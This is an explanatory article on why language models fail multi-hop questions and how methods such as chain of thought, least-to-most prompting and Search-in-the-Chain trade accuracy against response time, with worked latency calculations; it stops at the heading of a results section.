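# Breaking complex questions into steps in language models, and the cost in response time

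## Why multi-step questions fail, and what determines the wait for an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. A reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes, and each can start only after the previous one has finished.

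Many questions need more than one fact. To give the birth date of the director of *Jaws*, a model has to identify the director as Steven Spielberg, then recall that Spielberg was born on 18 December 1946. Each of these lookups is called a hop. Spielberg is the bridge entity, the result of the first hop that the second hop needs. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from the Wikidata database. One example is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

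A model can give a direct answer to a multi-step question, with no written reasoning first. It can also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning generated token by token before the answer. Or it can use decomposition, which means splitting the question into explicit sub-questions, answering each one, often in a separate call, and combining the results.

All of this applies with or without retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a search index and adds them to the prompt so that the model need not rely on what it learned in training. Retrieval supplies facts, but the question still takes several hops. *CIRAG* (2026), which describes a retrieval system for multi-hop questions, gives a trace for the question of which film has the older director, *God's Gift to Women* or *Aldri annet enn bråk*. The first search finds the directors, Michael Curtiz and Edith Carlmar. The system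 needs those names before it can search for their birth years (1886 and 1911).

Nobody is surprised when a model fails a two-hop question because it lacks one of the facts. The puzzling case is the model that has both. Press and colleagues gave this failure a measure in 2022, the compositionality gap: the share of questions a model gets wrong although it answers each of their sub-questions correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write a two-hop question as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* might lead from a film to its director and *g* from the director to a birth year. In those terms:

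$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both hops right but } g(f(x)) \text{ wrong}}{\text{questions with both hops right}}$$

The denominator includes only questions where the model gets each hop right on its own, so the gap excludes failures caused by missing knowledge. Suppose a model gets both hops right on 600 questions out of 1,000, but misses the full question on 240 of those 600. Its gap is 40%, whatever happened on the other 400. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap shrinks in larger models but was still present at 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

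### One pass has a fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token position, partly through attention, which reads from earlier positions, and passes the result to the next layer. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, has 80 layers and uses the same 80 for every question. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to update in parallel but doesn't add layers. Work in which each step uses the result of the last must fit within that fixed number of layers.

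The model can also continue the computation in the text it generates, because each new token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*, generating *T* tokens carries information through *T* successive passes instead of one.

Theorists have made this precise. Take *n* rearrangements of five objects, and decide whether carrying them out one after another puts every object back where it began. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove two things about this task, for transformers whose number of layers stays constant as *n* grows:

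- Without written steps, no such family of transformers solves the task for every *n*. This holds even if the list of numbers per token may grow polynomially with *n*, and each number may have on the order of log *n* bits in fixed-point format.
- With on the order of *n* written steps, such a family does exist. It needs lists of length on the order of log *n* and only a constant number of bits per number.

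The first half assumes a standard conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Under this conjecture, circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, even with gates that take majority votes over any number of inputs, cannot compute everything that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can. One pass of a transformer amounts to a constant-depth circuit of this kind, and the rearrangement task is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Both halves allow different weights for each *n*.

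The second half comes from a construction that gives a fair picture of what a chain of thought does. Each written token records the output of one logic gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the rest of the layer computes the result. Once the result is written down, it is available to the first layer, so the next step can use all of the model's layers again.

None of this predicts where a particular model will fail. The theorem concerns weights that could exist as *n* grows without limit, and training may or may not find them. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves, without the conjecture, a related bound on composing *L* functions in *L* layers. But *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that this bound guarantees failure for a real 28-layer model only when the prompt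 length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits, so evidence about ordinary questions has to come from measurement.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar task, with 60 possible rearrangements. Without written steps, a two-layer model kept track of about 8 rearrangements in a row, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Adding layers therefore let these models do more steps in sequence, and more than one step per layer, but only up to a limit. Models that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement were right at every length up to 128, the longest tested. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy dropped to chance, 1 in 60, which shows that the extra passes help only because of what the tokens record. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, gave similar results on a plain-language version. After four rotations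 of an object, it named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time with its chain of thought, and at most 3% of the time with filler of the same length.

Kurtulush tested three models from 2024 on mathematics problems. Their direct answers became steadily less accurate as the problems needed more serial steps, while their accuracy with a chain of thought hardly changed.

### Why two hops can already be too many

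Eighty layers should be more than enough for two lookups, so a lack of depth cannot fully explain the compositionality gap. The problem seems to be that the model can use a given fact only at certain layers.

Biran and colleagues decoded the internal states of six open models, layer by layer. The bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared only after it. That leaves the second lookup to the upper layers, which may not hold the fact it needs. To test this, they copied an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and resumed the pass from there, in effect running the model through the same layers twice. In up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is generous, because it counts a question as fixed if any pair of layers works, and finding the pair requires knowing the answer. Still, the result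 would be hard to explain if the fact were missing from the model.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and on two-hop questions built from some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second-hop fact was among those used to build the training questions. When the model had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued. The proposed explanation is that, for an isolated fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. On this account, the upper layers are never trained to look up facts, which they need to do for the second hop.

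This account is probably too simple for models trained on ordinary text. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) probed GPT-J, an older open model, on three-hop questions that it answered correctly. At the last position of the question, the probes could read the final answer at around layer 5 on average, but the bridge entities only at around layer 10. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied the chain from film to director to birth year in a small Llama 3 model and found no readable trace of the director when the model answered correctly. A model may have learned some questions that look like two hops to a person as a single association, which would let it answer them correctly without combining any steps.

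Facts stored for one-hop use do not seem to become available automatically in the middle of a computation, and ordinary training seems slow to change this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question, which asks for a year without mentioning the person in between. Most of the models stayed near random guessing. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage. These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may well do better.

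Writing out the intermediate answer, "Steven Spielberg", avoids the problem whichever explanation is right. The name re-enters the model at the first layer as ordinary text, so every layer is available for the one-hop question that remains. However, writing the name delays the final answer.

### Where the seconds go

Latency here means the time from sending a question to receiving the complete answer. A call to a model has two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. It then generates the remaining tokens one by one during decoding.

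Decoding is slow because the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory for every token, as Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Less LLM Serving*. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, and an Nvidia A100 chip reads about 2,039 gigabytes a second, so a token cannot take much less than 7 milliseconds on one such chip, however fast it does the arithmetic. Most of the chip's computing units sit idle during the read.

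In practice, then, it is the length of the answer that sets the wait. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Total duration rose in proportion to the number of output tokens and hardly depended on the length of the prompt, which mainly affected the time to the first token. A smaller experiment lets one read off a rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with two prompting styles. The longer chains averaged 299 tokens and 3.7 seconds, the shorter ones 51 tokens and 0.67 seconds. That comes to about 12 milliseconds for each additional token. (The short chains also cost 23 points of accuracy.)

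For *k* calls made in sequence, the latency is a sum:

$$T_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( o_i + n_i \tau + r_i \right)$$

Here *oᵢ* is the overhead of call *i* (network time and prefill), *nᵢ* is the number of output tokens, *τ* is the time per output token, and *rᵢ* is the time for any retrieval. Treating the overhead as fixed is an approximation, since prefill takes longer for longer prompts and requests may have to queue on a busy server. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) similarly sums model time and network time over the steps. Retrieval time depends on the method. In experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which retrieved notes on previously solved problems, keyword search took about 1 millisecond per question and search by similarity of meaning took about 100 milliseconds. A method that first generated a descriptive tag for the question took 683 milliseconds.

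When some calls do not depend on each other, they can run at the same time, and the sum no longer applies. One then draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each call to every call that needs its output. The latency is the length of the critical path, the longest sequence of calls that must wait for one another. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as

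$$T = \max_{p} \sum_{i \in p} t_i$$

where *p* runs over all paths through the graph and *tᵢ* is the time that call *i* takes. Speeding up a call that lies off the critical path saves nothing.

When call times vary, running two steps in parallel usually takes longer on average than either step alone. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the expected latency as the expected value of the larger of the two times. If each of two calls independently takes 0.5 or 1.5 seconds with equal probability, each averages 1 second, but the wait for both averages 1.25 seconds.

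Unlike response time, the monetary cost of an answer is the sum over every call in the graph, including calls that don't lengthen the wait. On school mathematics problems, Shi and colleagues found that self-consistency cost 4.1 times as much as a single chain of thought but took only 1.5 times as long. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer.

Throughput is the number of tokens that a machine generates per second for all its users together. Since reading the weights takes so long, operators let one reading serve many requests at once, which raises throughput but slows each individual request. Lian and colleagues quantified this tradeoff for an eight-chip server and prompts of about 65,000 tokens. The server produced 5,130 tokens a second with no limits on latency, and 2,050 under the settings that most favoured a quick first token.

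The same token therefore costs more to produce when it has to arrive quickly. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off between speed and cost per token in *Inference economics of language models*. Providers have begun to charge for speed. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) cite Amazon's priority tier and the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as examples.

### A worked example: *Jaws* and *Alien*

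Who is older, the director of *Jaws* or the director of *Alien*? The question breaks into five sub-questions on three levels:

1. Who directed *Jaws*? Who directed *Alien*? (Steven Spielberg; Ridley Scott)
2. When was Spielberg born? When was Scott born? (18 December 1946; 30 November 1937)
3. Which date is earlier? (Scott's, so the director of *Alien* is older.)

The two questions on the first level do not depend on each other, and neither do the two on the second. But nobody can know to ask for Scott's birth date before learning that it matters.

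This example assumes an overhead of 0.3 seconds per call, 20 milliseconds per output token and 35 tokens for each sub-question. The call that splits up the question also writes 35 tokens, the last comparison serves as the final answer, and there is no retrieval. These timings are illustrative but plausible. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a chain of thought of 331 tokens took 6.92 seconds, or 21 milliseconds per token including overhead.

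| Way of answering | Calls | Output tokens | Calculation (seconds) | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 5 | 0.3 + 5 × 0.02 | 0.4 s |
| One written chain | 1 | 175 | 0.3 + 175 × 0.02 | 3.8 s |
| Decomposition, calls in sequence | 6 | 210 | 6 × (0.3 + 35 × 0.02) | 6.0 s |
| Decomposition, independent calls in parallel | 6 | 210 | 4 × (0.3 + 35 × 0.02) | 4.0 s |

The parallel version still makes six calls, but it runs them in four consecutive stages: splitting the question, finding the directors, finding their birth dates and comparing the dates. *From Evidence to Trajectory* (2025) shows a system doing this for two other films, sending both director searches together and then both birth-date searches. Running the calls in parallel saves 2 seconds but no money, because the number of tokens is the same.

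The parallel version is slower than a single chain, which does everything in order, because of overhead. The chain incurs the 0.3-second overhead once, while the parallel version incurs it four times along its critical path and saves only the time it takes to write 35 tokens. The parallel version would be faster if the overhead were below about 0.23 seconds per call. It would also be faster with a slower model. At 50 milliseconds per token, the single chain takes 9.1 seconds and the parallel version 8.2. Retrieval by similarity of meaning, at 0.1 seconds for each of the four lookups, would add 0.4 seconds to the sequential version but only 0.2 to the parallel one.

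## Least-to-most prompting

In the *Jaws* and *Alien* example, the model could answer some of the sub-questions at the same time. Least-to-most prompting instead orders sub-questions from easiest to hardest and answers them one at a time, so that each answer can build on the earlier ones. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the name from educational psychology, where it means teaching a skill through a graded series of prompts.

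Least-to-most prompting was meant to fix a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022, people usually got a chain of thought by putting a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. This worked well when the new problem resembled the examples, but poorly when it was harder than any of them.

### How the two stages work

The method needs no training, only two prompts with worked examples:

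1. One call splits the question. Its prompt shows how to split a few similar questions, then gives the new one, and the model replies with a list of sub-problems.
2. Each sub-problem then gets a call of its own. The prompt shows a few solved examples, then every sub-problem answered so far with its answer, then the next sub-problem. The original question comes last, and the reply to it is the final answer.

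Last-letter concatenation shows this most clearly. The model receives a list of words and joins their last letters, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The task is trivial for a computer program, but researchers can make it harder for the model by adding words.

The splitting prompt breaks this list into "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. The solving prompt has two examples. In the first, the last letters of "think" and "machine" are "k" and "e", which together make "ke". The second example reuses the first result, "ke", takes the "g" from the end of "learning", and joins them into "keg".

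Programmers would recognise a recursive procedure. The two-word example is the base case, which the model solves directly. The three-word example is the recursive step, which reduces any longer list to a list one word shorter:

$$f(w_1, \dots, w_n) = f(w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}) \,\Vert\, \text{last}(w_n)$$

Here *f* is the answer for a list and ‖ joins two strings. Together, the two examples cover lists of any length.

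The chain-of-thought prompt in the comparison uses the same two lists. The only difference is that its solution for the three-word list finds "k", "e" and "g" from scratch and joins all three at once, so it doesn't show how a longer list relates to a shorter one.

### Why the lists got easier

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. They tested 500 lists of each length, all longer than those in the prompt. Direct answers were wrong every time. The accuracy of the other two methods, in per cent, was:

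| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

The advantage of least-to-most prompting does not come from extra examples. Its solving prompt had two examples and 123 tokens, while a chain-of-thought prompt with eight examples and 573 tokens reached only 38.4% accuracy on 12-word lists.

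Least-to-most prompting seems to lose accuracy on longer lists mostly because they need more joins. A list of *n* words needs *n* − 1 joins, so if all of them have to succeed, an overall accuracy of *A* implies a success rate of *A*^(1/(*n*−1)) per join. For least-to-most prompting, this rate is 98.0% on 4-word lists and 97.3% on 12-word lists, so each join stays about equally hard. For chain of thought, the rate falls from 94.4% to 90.1%.

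In all five chain-of-thought failures shown in the paper's appendix, the model finds every letter correctly but then joins them incorrectly. For example, it joined "n", "e", "s", "n" into "ness". A chain of thought in this format joins all the letters in one step, which gets longer as the list grows, whereas least-to-most prompting adds one letter at a time.

Joining the letters was still the weak point. Of 20 failures on 12-word lists, 19 involved a dropped or added letter and one involved a wrong last letter. On 4-word lists, 7 of 20 failures occurred because the model applied the recursive step to the first two words instead of the base case. Adding two examples to the prompt eliminated that mistake.

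Least-to-most prompting also has no mechanism for catching errors. On one eight-word list, the model joined "yett" and "r" into "yettar". In each of the three remaining calls, it took the previous answer as given and extended it, so the final answer was "yettarely" instead of "yettrely".

Least-to-most prompting depends on the model being able to do each individual step. The older code-davinci-001 scored 19.6% on 4-word lists with least-to-most prompting and 13.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. On 12-word lists, it scored practically zero with either method.

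It is less clear whether the separate calls matter. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model could keep a running result ("k", "ke", "keg") within a single reply and would then make the same small joins. Zhou and colleagues did not test that variant on the lists, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the running result from that of the extra calls. This distinction is important for latency because keeping a running result adds only some tokens.

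### Commands, arithmetic and reading

The most striking result came from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look around right thrice and walk" into sequences of actions. In its length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than any in the training data. The splitting prompt has 8 examples and breaks the example command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The solving prompt has 14 examples and writes repetition in shorthand, so that "look twice" becomes "LOOK" * 2. A script then expands the shorthand.

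Least-to-most prompting got 99.7% of the length split right, against 16.2% for a chain of thought with the same 14 examples and 16.7% for direct answers. Specialised systems had needed more than 15,000 training examples. The comparison isn't quite fair to those systems, because Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 examples to cover the meaning of the whole command language. The model was shown the rules instead of having to infer them from a sample, and splitting let it apply them to longer commands.

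The model failed on only 13 commands, never because it split a command badly. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around", for example repeating an action 9 times instead of 12. In the other seven, it read "after" as "and", which reverses the order of the actions.

The gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were much smaller. Here both prompts contained a single two-step example about apples. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the number of steps in the reference solution:

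| Steps needed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.68 | 67.29 | 59.39 | 39.07 | 60.87 |
| Least-to-most | 74.53 | 68.91 | 59.73 | 45.23 | 62.39 |

Almost all of the benefit is in the last group, and least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems. The researchers then wrote better prompts for both methods, using several examples from the GSM8K training set. The advantage disappeared, as chain of thought scored 68.61% and least-to-most scored 68.01%. Most test problems now needed no more steps than the examples did. This fits the method's original purpose of getting from easy examples to harder problems, since it adds little when the examples are already hard enough.

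Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on the questions with numerical answers in DROP, a dataset of questions about passages of text. On football reports, it scored 73.42%, while chain of thought scored 59.56%, below the 62.73% for direct answers. On other passages, least-to-most prompting scored 82.45% and chain of thought 74.77%. The gain over chain of thought varied a lot between models, and with a 540-billion-parameter model it was under 3 points on football reports.

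One passage lists 93,000 Mormons, 25,000 Jewish adherents and 12,000 Muslims, among other religious groups, and the question is how many more Mormons there were than Muslims. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model subtracted the 25,000 Jewish adherents instead of the 12,000 Muslims. With least-to-most prompting, it looked up each number in a separate step and got the correct answer, 81,000.

Of 20 failures on DROP, 13 came from a wrong answer to a sub-question and 4 from a bad split, such as one that only rephrased the question. In the other 3, the reference answer was wrong. The written steps can also lead to a right answer without showing how the model found it. Asked when a woman married and when she died, the model gave the correct years, 1580 and 1597, but both times quoted as evidence a sentence that contains neither year.

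### What a list of 12 words costs in seconds

Zhou and colleagues report no timings, but their printed outputs show roughly how many calls the method needs. For a list of 12 words, one call splits the problem and 11 calls solve it, starting with the first two words. That makes 12 calls, or 13 if the one-word list "think" gets its own call, as the splitting prompt suggests. Chain-of-thought prompting takes one call, whereas these must run one after another because each needs the previous call's answer.

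The worked example in the previous section assumed 0.3 seconds of overhead per call and 20 milliseconds per output token. Those assumptions are reasonable for a later commercial model. They give 4.4 seconds for a chain of 205 tokens, and *Chain of Draft* (2025) reports 4.2 seconds for chains of that length from GPT-4o. With token counts estimated from the printed outputs, the comparison looks like this:

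| Method, 12-word list | Calls | Output tokens | Calculation (seconds) | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | about 220 | 0.3 + 220 × 0.02 | 4.7 s |
| Least-to-most | 12 | about 1,000 | 12 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.02 | 23.6 s |

Writing the tokens takes 20 seconds, while the calls themselves add only 3.6. Each answer repeats the list so far and the running string, so the answers get longer as the list does, and their total length grows roughly with the square of the number of words. At 24 words, the same calculation gives more than a minute. A shorter answer format would save far more time than faster connections.

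Reusing the processed prompt saves little time. Each solving prompt consists of the previous prompt, the model's answer to it and one new sub-problem, so a server can keep the internal states it computed for the earlier tokens and run prefill only on the new ones. For the 12-word list, this cuts the prompt tokens to process from about 6,000 to about 1,000. But prefill is faster than generation, and at an assumed 10,000 prompt tokens a second, the saving is half a second out of almost 24.

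Reuse saves more when the prompts share a long text, as in DROP, where every sub-question about a passage needs that passage. It cannot shorten decoding, remove the network trip for each call, or let a call start before the previous answer exists.

On GSM8K the method is much faster, because the version with the apple example merges the two stages. In one call the model lists the sub-questions and solves them in order, and a short second request asks for the final number. Under the same assumptions, listing two sub-questions adds about half a second and the second request a little less. That seems a small delay for a gain of 6 points on the longest problems. The version with better prompts separates the stages again. One of its examples, about a freelancer's earnings, splits into six sub-questions, which makes eight calls in sequence when the splitting call and the original question are included.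 The method was no more accurate overall than a single chain of thought.

### Finding the right sub-questions

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that splitting prompts do not transfer well between domains. A prompt that shows how to split mathematics problems does not teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the invention of the laptop. In their own experiments, they wrote separate splitting examples for word lists, SCAN and GSM8K, and two sets for DROP, one for football and one for everything else.

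They also found that splitting can be hard within a single domain. Almost every GSM8K problem that the model failed became solvable once a person wrote the sub-questions. As they remark, whoever has found the right sub-questions for a mathematics problem has more or less solved it. (A person who writes them may also do some of the reasoning, so this doesn't show what the model could achieve with a better plan of its own.)

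Splitting was rarely a problem on the other tasks. In a separate test, the model split word lists with 100% accuracy. Bad splits appeared in none of the 13 SCAN failures and in 4 of the 20 DROP failures that the researchers examined. So the method brought its largest gains where splitting was easy. This somewhat weakens the case for it as a general technique, because a programmer could split a word list with one line of code, without a language model.

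*Reason from Future* (2025) raises a different objection. Least-to-most prompting fixes all its sub-problems before solving any of them, without the information the solutions would provide, so the list may be wrong or incomplete. A fixed list works for finding the birth date of the director of *Jaws*, because the second question can refer to "that director" and the first answer supplies the name. But *The Matrix* had two directors, and if the list includes only one birth date, a question about the other can't be added.

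### Dynamic least-to-most prompting

SCAN has a vocabulary of about 20 words. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to language closer to ordinary English. They used CFQ, where a model translates English questions into database queries, and COGS, where it translates sentences into logical notation. Both test whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

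Least-to-most prompting is harder to apply to ordinary language than to SCAN commands for three reasons. Sentences with ordinary grammar are harder to split into parts. The necessary knowledge does not fit into one prompt, since the model has to know the names of more than 50 types and relations for CFQ alone. And the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence, so a model that translated the phrase on its own would have to guess. In one CFQ question, "art director" means that someone was art director of a particular film, and in another it means only that the person is an art director by profession.

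Dynamic least-to-most prompting changes the procedure accordingly:

- A series of prompts has the model parse the sentence, identifying clauses, then noun phrases, then verb phrases. The result is a tree instead of a plain list.
- Software compares this tree with those of stored examples and picks the ones that cover as many of its parts as possible. For CFQ it chooses between 4 and 35 examples from a pool of 1,000.
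- The tree yields a series of complete questions of increasing difficulty, such as "What was produced by an art director", and the model translates them in order with the earlier translations in the prompt. Because each one is a full sentence, its phrases keep some context.

With code-davinci-002, the method reached 95.0% on CFQ, averaged over three test sets. The best earlier system scored 90.9% after training on the full data, which has about a hundred times as many examples as the pool. On COGS the method reached 99.2%, about as good as the best trained systems. It is more general than the original but still has the transfer problem, since Drozdov and colleagues wrote different parsing prompts for CFQ and COGS.

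On 500 CFQ questions, the dynamic method was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for chain of thought, and was more than twice as fast. The speed difference is weaker evidence about latency than it seems, because the chain-of-thought baseline used self-consistency with 16 outputs per question. A single chain would have been less accurate but presumably much quicker. The 16 outputs could also run in parallel, since they are independent, while the dynamic method has to answer its sub-questions in sequence.

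### Later tests

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) retested least-to-most prompting with Llama 3 70B in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. They used a variant of the letter task in which the model joins, for example, the third letter of every word. Their least-to-most baseline puts all the steps into one call, with the model writing out a running result, and adds self-consistency. They compared it with a recursive method that splits the list into smaller lists, solves those separately and merges the answers.

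Splitting lists of fewer than 20 words brought no benefit. Somewhere between 20 and 50 words, the recursive method, which itself used least-to-most prompting on the short pieces, began to outperform least-to-most prompting alone. It also took less total time, but only because the baselines had to generate several samples per question. The researchers say a single least-to-most chain would be faster.

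They also work out when splitting can pay at all. Let *s* be the probability of a correct split, *m* that of a correct merge, *aᵢ* the accuracy on piece *i* and *d* the accuracy of solving the whole problem without splitting it. Splitting into *w* pieces is more accurate only if

$$s \cdot m \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{w} a_i > d$$

No factor on the left can exceed 1, so *s* · *m* and the accuracy on each piece must both be greater than *d*. Suppose the model solves the whole problem 70% of the time, splits correctly 95% of the time and merges correctly 90% of the time. With two pieces, it needs over 90% accuracy on each for splitting to improve on 70%. This condition gets harder to meet as the model gets better at solving the whole problem. The formula assumes that a wrong piece always ruins the answer, but in these experiments the model sometimes corrected a wrong piece during the merge.

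The same work tests the transfer problem. With examples from other kinds of task, the recursive method still beat chain of thought with self-consistency on lists of more than 10 to 20 words. So a splitting prompt can transfer to a task it does not mention. The transfer was not very far, though, because one of the examples splits a list of words into three shorter lists to find the longest word, which is nearly the split that the letter task requires.

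Small open models still have the underlying weakness. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3-8B from 2025, on last-letter concatenation and six other tasks that can be lengthened without requiring a different skill. Even with a chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as problems got longer. Most errors on each task were of one or two types, much as most errors in 2022 were joining errors. Models trained for SCAN also still lose accuracy as the required output gets longer, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

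Larger models can also struggle with long lists. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on simple lookups in lists. On the version with numbers, all three were right less than half the time with 32 items and less than a tenth of the time with 100. On the version with letters, accuracy was above 65% even with 100 items. Each question required a single lookup and wasn't split into steps, so the results don't show whether least-to-most prompting would help.

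Nobody appears to have rerun the original procedure, with its separate call for every sub-problem, on a leading model from 2026. There would be little to gain on GSM8K, where GPT-4o already solved 95.4% of the problems with a plain chain of thought in the *Chain of Draft* experiments, compared with about 61% for code-davinci-002 in 2022. The worked examples may even hurt models that reason by default. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) cites DeepSeek's finding that examples in the prompt consistently made its R1 model worse.

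## Search-in-the-Chain

Least-to-most prompting builds each step on the previous answer without checking it. Software could look up each answer, but the top result may be about the wrong person and lead the model to abandon a fact it had right. A model that stops to search after every sub-question also never plans beyond the next one.

*Search-in-the-Chain* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) proposed a method called SearChain, meant to avoid both problems. The model first tries to answer every sub-question from memory. Software then checks those answers against Wikipedia and intervenes only where the model has marked a sub-question as unanswered or the evidence against its answer looks strong.

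### One round at a time

The prompt asks for a "global reasoning chain", meaning all the steps from question to answer in one reply. One worked example in the prompt asks where Greyhound buses leave from in the birthplace of the performer of *Spirit If...*. Its chain has three queries: who the performer is (Kevin Drew), where Drew was born (Toronto) and where the buses leave from there (Toronto Coach Terminal). For a new question, the procedure is:

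1. The model writes a chain of search queries, each with an answer from memory. If it doesn't know an answer, it marks that query as unsolved.
2. Software goes through the chain in order. For each query it has not handled before, it retrieves one document, the top search result.
3. A reader, which is a separate model trained to find answers in a passage, copies out the words that best answer the query and gives a confidence score.
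4. If the query was unsolved, or if the reader is confident and disagrees with the model, the software sends the model the document and the reader's answer. That ends the round. Otherwise the software moves on to the next query.
5. The model writes a new chain that starts from the query in question, and the checking begins again. This goes on until a whole chain passes, for at most five rounds.

A last call then writes the final answer from the checked queries and attaches a reference to the supporting document after each fact.

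Xu and colleagues describe the successive chains as branches of a tree. SearChain restarts from whichever node fails the check, whereas an ordinary depth-first search that hits a dead end goes back one node and tries another branch.

The software stops at the first problem, so each round repairs at most one node, and a chain with three independent mistakes needs at least three more chains. LlamaIndex's *Searchain*, an open reimplementation, has a limit of five chains. When it reaches that limit, it returns the latest final answer the model wrote, even if the search has just contradicted it.

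### A wrong director, corrected

Suppose someone asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, and the model misremembers the director. (The mistake and the reader's score are invented.)

In the first round, the model writes that George Lucas directed *Jaws* and was born on 14 May 1944. The software retrieves a page for the first query, and the reader extracts "Steven Spielberg" with a score of 6. Because the score is above the threshold of 1.5 and the name does not appear in the model's answer, the software sends a correction and never looks up Lucas's birth date.

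In the second round, the model starts from Spielberg, adds a query about his birth date, and answers it with 18 December 1946. The software skips the query about the director because it has already handled that one. The reader finds the same date in the page for the second query, so the chain passes.

With the timings assumed for the *Jaws* and *Alien* example, a chain that passes on the first try takes 2.7 seconds, including the final call. The correction raises that to 4.4 seconds, not counting the searches. Because the model answers everything from memory first, a wrong bridge entity makes the rest of the chain useless, as happened with the sentence about Lucas's birthday.

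The test for disagreement is crude. For short answers, it only checks whether the reader's words appear in the model's answer. If the page has "December 18, 1946" and the model writes the same date in a different format, a literal comparison finds a mismatch and triggers another round, although both are right.

### When search can overrule the model

For a query *qᵢ* with the model's answer *aᵢ*, let *gᵢ* be the reader's answer and *fᵢ* its score. The rule is:

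$$\text{feedback} = \begin{cases} \text{supply } g_i & \text{if } q_i \text{ is marked unsolved} \\ \text{correct to } g_i & \text{if } f_i > 1.5 \text{ and } g_i \text{ is not in } a_i \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score is a raw output of the reader, not a probability, so a threshold of 1.5 does not carry over to a different reader. Xu and colleagues started at 1.0, raised the threshold in steps of 0.1 and kept the value that gave the best results on four sets of general-knowledge questions. A higher threshold would leave more of the model's errors uncorrected, while a lower one would let more bad pages override good answers.

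The threshold doesn't apply to unsolved queries, because the model has given no answer that a page could wrongly replace. Information from a doubtful page can therefore still enter the chain at these queries. The software also checks each query only once, so a wrong correction stays in the chain unless the model itself drops it.

The software checks long answers differently, by measuring how much wording they share with the document on a scale from 0 to 1. It treats an overlap of 0.35 or less as a conflict. The exact threshold made little difference, as the average score on long answers stayed between 25.50 and 25.58 for every setting from 0.30 to 0.50.

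### Results on eight datasets

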